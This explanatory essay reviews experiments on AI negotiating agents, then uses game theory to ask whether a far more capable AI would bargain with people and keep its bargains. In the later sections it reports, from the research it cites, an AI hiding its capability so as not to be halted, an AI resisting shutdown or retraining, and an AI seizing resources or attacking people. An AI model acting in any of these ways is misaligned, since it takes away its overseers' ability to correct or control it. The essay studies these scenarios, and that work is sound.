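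| Form of help | Players who would choose it again | Change in the group's total gain, in percentage points of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 |

Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after a correction for testing three forms of help. Players weren't randomly assigned to get help or go without, because the figures for players without AI came from the earlier study. The effect also looks a little suspicious because it is so large. Adding 8.4 points to the 53.7% that people reached without AI gives about 62%, but the AI reached only 59.5% when it played every role in simulations, and players with a delegate used it for only about half their offers.

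The researchers attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. Players with an adviser changed 29% of the offers it recommended, and they lowered offers more often than they raised them. Only about 30% of players with a coach revised an offer after it commented.

Their own figures only partly support this explanation. Other players accepted almost as many AI-assisted offers with an adviser as with a delegate, and those offers were almost as valuable. The larger difference was in the offers people made by themselves, which created more value in the games with delegates. People may have learned from the delegates' offers what a good trade looked like, or the better traders may have preferred to make their own offers when the only alternative was giving up control.

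Players who had access to a delegate but never used it for an offer earned 21.6% more than players in the earlier study. This too could be chance, but there was no sign that the delegates exploited these players.

The game's time limit also put the adviser at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond, which left them little time to judge its advice. A small supplier with an afternoon to consider a chatbot's offer might benefit more from an adviser.

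People who found the game demanding earned less, and those who wanted AI help found it more demanding than those who didn't. So the players who most needed help seem to have been the ones who wanted it. But everyone in a group had access to the same help, and the clearest gain was in the group's total, so the experiment doesn't show how much an amateur with AI help would get against a stronger opponent.

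### A trial with real sellers

A trial on Xianyu, the second-hand marketplace, could come closer to an answer. In *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Deng (2026) registered a plan for 100 buyers to contact 2,000 sellers. The plan splits the contacts equally among four conditions: buyers bargain without AI, get only information from it, get information and messages they must send unchanged, or get information and messages they may edit.

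This design could show whether the buyers mainly lack information or skill, and whether the human filter helps or hurts when the seller is a real person and the price is real. The trial was due to end on May 31, 2026, but no results have appeared yet.

### When both sides have help

Even if the trial shows that AI helps buyers get lower prices, sellers can use agents too. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that unequal access to agents, and differences in their quality and number, may create new gaps in power. On this view, negotiators who use AI help still compete with each other, but through their agents.

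Anthropic's estimates show how that could happen. Suppose both sides start with Haiku. If the seller switches to Opus, the price rises by $2.68. If the buyer then switches too, the price falls back to within 23 cents of where it started. If Opus costs each side $1 more per deal, both had a good reason to switch, but both end up about $1 worse off.

For someone who bargains badly, though, an equal contest would be an improvement. If both sides have equally good agents, the capability gap between the people matters much less, and the remaining imbalance comes mostly from differences in their outside options and information. The house seller whose other offer has dropped to 200 would still get 350 instead of 400, however good her agent is. Her agent could improve her outside option by contacting more buyers than she has time for, but the buyer's agent could also look for more houses.

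AI help can also create value that doesn't come from the other side. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car rental market with language models as renters, assistants and sellers. The contracts included an extra charge that renters could avoid by canceling an add-on before a deadline. The renters read the terms on most days but canceled in time in only 36% of rentals. With an assistant that could cancel for them, this rose to 97%.

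Renters with such an assistant saved $13.70 a day if the sellers kept their terms fixed. After the sellers adapted, mainly by raising their daily rates, the saving was $8.70. Of that, $3.70 came from renters getting a car on days when they would otherwise have failed to book one and had to take taxis. Sellers had little reason to resist this part of the saving, since it gave them more customers.

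The higher rates could have hurt renters without an assistant, and a simpler model had predicted that they would pay $3.60 more a day. In the simulation they paid only about $0.40 more, partly because sellers also cut the fees for everyone, and that difference could be due to chance. The simulated renters usually followed advice. Real renters may behave differently, because they rarely read the terms and may ignore advice, as many players did in *Choose Your Agent*.

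Sellers could also change the procedure. If a contract allowed cancellation only by phone, renters with an assistant canceled in time in at most 13% of cases. Better bargaining wouldn't have helped, because the assistant couldn't make the call. Few of the simulated sellers set up such obstacles, but Huang and Xiao point out that real companies already block buying agents or take them to court.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies for inequality between agents, but says the problem is unlikely to be easy to solve. One remedy is to provide everyone with a basic agent. The other is to give agents credentials, so that people can have theirs deal only with agents of similar ability. The paper adds that agents could also reduce the power that online platforms already have over their users.

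Credentials would work best in a market like Anthropic's, where someone who avoids one trader can easily find another. They would do little for a small supplier that depends on one large buyer, because refusing to deal with the buyer's stronger agent would leave the supplier with only its poor outside option. A basic agent would be more useful to that supplier, provided it bargained better than the supplier could alone. That isn't certain, since business students with recent coaching held their own against GPT-5 in a job negotiation. None of these experiments tested the same person against a strong agent both alone and using a weak agent.

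## Whether a far more capable AI would bargain and keep its bargains

The agents in these experiments made mistakes that a person could exploit, such as giving in to high opening offers or revealing a budget. An AI far beyond human ability would presumably make few such mistakes. Nobody has tested people against such a negotiator, so the arguments rest on theory and on how other very unequal parties behave, including countries and ants.

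### An opening number that tells the buyer nothing

Suppose the house buyer has an agent that draws the correct conclusion from everything it hears. A seller with a rival offer of 300 would like the agent to believe she has one of 400. A seller loses nothing by opening at 480, so she will open there whether her rival offer is 300 or 400. The agent therefore learns nothing from the opening price and should ignore it.

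The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument about countries in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A threatened country does best to announce whatever will make its rival demand least, however willing it is to fight. The rival knows this and disregards the announcement. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders expected Russia to bluster and hardly changed their minds.

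A signal is informative only if a weak party could not send it or would not want to. The seller can show the agent a signed offer of 400, or turn down a real offer of 390 while it watches. A seller with nothing better than 300 can do neither, though she gains the most from being overestimated. Today's models respond to opening offers, but an agent that reasons correctly would not be influenced by them.

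The right to propose should keep its value better, since a responder that cared only about points would accept the theoretical offer of 16 in the Osaka game. But even a perfect reasoner may refuse a low offer if others will hear of it. Fearon notes that small nations sometimes fight wars they expect to lose so that they seem hard to subjugate. An AI that bargains with millions of people has a similar reason to refuse some of their offers.

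### What a seller gives away by talking

A correct reasoner can also use what people say against them. Suppose the buyer's agent can pay up to 500 and will make one final offer. It estimates that 40% of such sellers would take 300 and that the rest need 400. Offering 400 always succeeds and gains the buyer 100, while offering 300 would gain 200 but succeeds only 40% of the time, for an average gain of 80. So the agent offers 400, and a seller who would have taken 300 gets 100 more than she needed.

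Now suppose she first asks how soon the buyer can pay. If 60% of the weaker sellers ask this but only 30% of the others do, the chance that she is one of the weaker ones rises to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.3} = 57\%$$

An offer of 300 is now worth 114 on average, so the agent makes that offer instead. The question has cost her 100. A human buyer is unlikely to know those percentages, but an AI with records of many sales could estimate them.

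Saying less protects her only if stronger sellers also say little. If everyone with a rival offer of 400 shows it, the agent can infer from her silence that she doesn't have one. She is safest keeping quiet about things that sellers can't prove or rarely mention, such as why she is moving.

Sealed bids leave no room for haggling. If several agents want to buy the house, each can submit one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it does best to bid its true limit, the most it is willing to pay. If two agents have limits of 500 and 460, the house sells for 460, no matter how much either has worked out about the seller. This requires at least two buyers who don't collude.

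With a single buyer, both sides could submit a sealed price and trade halfway between the two if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. The seller sends no messages that could reveal her lowest price. But she has reason to ask for more than her minimum, and the agent has reason to offer less than its maximum, so they may miss a good deal. If she writes 420 and the agent writes 390, there is no sale, although any price from 300 to 500 would have suited both.

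Whoever opens the bids also has to keep them secret. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), an AI system could earn trust by credibly committing to erase private information. It could compare the two sides' limits, announce a price and then erase the limits, as long as both sides could check that it had erased them.

### A promise that will not hold tomorrow

Even a fair deal is worth little if the other side can change its terms later. Fearon showed that this problem can cause a war between two sides that understand each other perfectly and would both prefer peace. The version of his model below replaces the two countries with people and an AI.

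People and the AI divide an income of 100 a year. Each side values money received a year from now at 90% of money received today, so the whole stream is worth 1,000 today. If they fought this year, people would have a 70% chance of winning. From next year on, the AI will be stronger and people's chance will be 20%. The winner takes all future income, and fighting costs each side 50.

| What people do | What it is worth to them today |
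|---|---|
| Fight now | 650 |
| Keep 70 a year under a permanent agreement | 700 |
| Take all 100 this year and bargain again next year | 235 |

The AI would also prefer the permanent agreement, which gives it 300, to fighting now, which gives it only 250. But next year fighting will be worth just 150 to people, so they will accept 15 a year, and the AI will have no reason to keep paying them 70. People can foresee this. Even if the AI gave them the whole first year's income, they would end up with only 235, so they fight now.

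Fighting here could mean shutting the AI down rather than using weapons. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) considers a version in which people can halt the development of more capable AI. They do so whenever the later deal would give them less than today's, even if both sides would gain from a different deal that the AI can't credibly promise.

The size and speed of the shift in power matter most. *War as a Commitment Problem* traces several causes of war to large, rapid shifts. In the example, if people's chance of winning fell only from 70% to 67%, waiting could be worth up to 658 to them, and they would not need to fight.

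Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes Debs and Monteiro's qualification that if a country can fully observe its rival's military investments, it can deter them in advance, so the commitment problem never leads to war. But an AI's growing ability may be hard to observe. In Mohseni's model, if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI will hide its ability as long as hiding is not too burdensome and these AIs are not too common. This applies even to an AI that shares human goals, if it values being allowed to continue.

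### What could make the promise hold

Courts deter breaches of ordinary deals by making the penalty larger than the gain, but they can't do this for every deal. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that a contract between people and AI systems not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because after a successful breach there might be no court left to sue in. Penalties also have to grow with the AI's output, because a fixed penalty equal to a tenth of that output today will equal only a thousandth of it once the output has grown a hundredfold.

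A third party could guarantee the agreement if it remains stronger than the AI and continues to care about the weaker side. A guarantor that strong may have to be another AI. As Mohseni argues, people then depend on how much that AI cares about them, which is the problem they were trying to avoid.

Repeated dealings help sustain bargains if both sides value future business and the cheated side can retaliate. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on punishing a betrayal later, however long they expect to be neighbors, because the victim would be dead.

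Exchange in small steps limits what either side can steal. A supplier who delivers $100,000 of goods in a hundred equal lots, each paid for before the next, never risks more than $1,000. This works only if no single step changes the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for tiny islands that it considered necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared that Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. An AI paid in computing power may likewise be stronger in the next negotiation.

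An AI might also be able to bind itself, for instance by running software that others can inspect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, but warns that the same ability enables extortion. Schelling's advice to limit one's own options also works for the stronger party, so an AI that could prove it was unable to raise its offer could leave a seller with barely more than she would get without a deal.

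Mohseni adds that people should set up any such device while they can still halt development, because one they negotiate later will reflect the AI's greater power.

### Trading with ants

An AI far stronger than people might not bother to negotiate. People who expect this often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that they are wrong about why humans don't. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning pipes, mending cracks or chasing away other insects. Nobody can get this work by force, since killing the ants yields only dirt and crumbs.

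She roughly estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and that $5 might be enough to draw them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a small animal's carcass at about 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria's floor collects less than 50 grams of crumbs, so the ants could clean it for $5, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

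Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. Ants may also lack the concepts and the memory to keep an agreement. If they could understand even the simple message that leaving the kitchen would get them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. An AI can talk to people, so the communication obstacle doesn't apply to it.

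She accepts that at some point AI will probably be able to do everything people do, but it could become very powerful long before then. Even people with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way. That gives them something to sell, though the AI would never need to pay more than it would cost to remove them.

Horses are a less comforting comparison. They understood people well enough to work for them for thousands of years, yet Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Communication makes trade possible, but it doesn't stop the other side from finding a cheaper substitute.

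### Taking instead of buying

A stronger party can also take what it would otherwise buy. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) examines the limits on this, assuming an AI that cares nothing for people and that no government can punish. Suppose the AI can seize 100 this year but only 10 in each later year, because people stop producing much that it can steal. If it takes 40 a year instead, people keep working. The AI does better by taking 40 as long as it values next year's income at more than two-thirds of this year's.

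Thompson compares such an AI to a rational autocrat and what it takes from people to taxes. A more patient AI would take less, so training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could backfire. The people it taxes survive because they are productive, not because they bargain, and they get nothing in return for what it takes. If they could move to a rival AI's territory, the first AI might take less to keep them.

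People have more leverage over goods that don't exist yet. In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people, so it has no reason to leave anything for later. If people produce only what they need for themselves, there is little to steal, and a sufficiently patient AI will pay in advance for more. This leverage protects their labor but not their land or power plants, which already exist and can be seized.

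Salib and Goldstein use an example to show how the threat of force shapes a deal. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting, and they can bargain over the remaining 20%. If the AI instead has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it can expect 98% from fighting, so people can hope for at most 2% from a deal. Such an AI might well negotiate a deal and keep it, but the deal could leave people with almost nothing.

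### Property and contracts for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could make continued trade worth more to an AI than conflict. They focus mainly on AI systems that don't share human goals and whose abilities are within a wide margin of human level. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. The developer can delete it or take whatever it earns, so the system has little to lose by resisting. They illustrate the result with these payoffs, where attacking the AI includes shutting it down or retraining it.

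| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People do not attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. On this account, a legal right not to be shut down wouldn't solve the problem, because it benefits the AI only at people's expense, and the AI would expect people to withdraw it.

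"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue when they are harmed. An AI could then develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and both sides would gain. In the paper's model, each exchange earns each side 3 points, so after 1,667 exchanges both have more than the 5,000 points that a successful surprise attack would bring. Trade also gives each side a reason to want the other to survive, which the gunslingers lack.

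Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and say that it would generally just mean more exchanges. But more exchanges can't always make up for impatience. If each exchange is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, the total can't exceed $3/(1-\delta)$, which is more than 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. The AI would then have to value gains a year away at 80% or more of today's if it traded once a day, or about 97% if it traded once a week. The points are arbitrary, but the argument works best when trade is frequent or each deal is large.

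Trust remains a problem even for a patient AI, because attacking is still the best response to an expected attack. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total. Trading then beats attacking only if the other side is more than 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would itself help by signaling that people intend to cooperate.

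They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace. In one randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But both sides were people, and neither could replace the other's work.

The proposal therefore depends on whether people will still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, and it would gain more from hiring them as its own time became more valuable. If it were short of energy, however, feeding people would use up what it needed most. Salib and Goldstein concede that it would then have an incentive to seize the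 power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a decent wage. In Mohseni's model, an AI that could produce 70% as much without people will leave them at most 30% of resources in exchange for their help. If they need 40% to live as well as they did before AI, they can't get it through voluntary exchange. Competition between AI systems for human help can't raise the share above 30% either. If several groups of people can supply the same help, they undercut one another, and each ends up with no more than it would get without a deal.

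Property rights could also make AI systems more dangerous, since they could spend their earnings on weapons or on improving themselves. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on not doing so, and would not include a right to self-copy or self-improve. They argue that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines can deter it. They don't expect this to restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had no use for their work.
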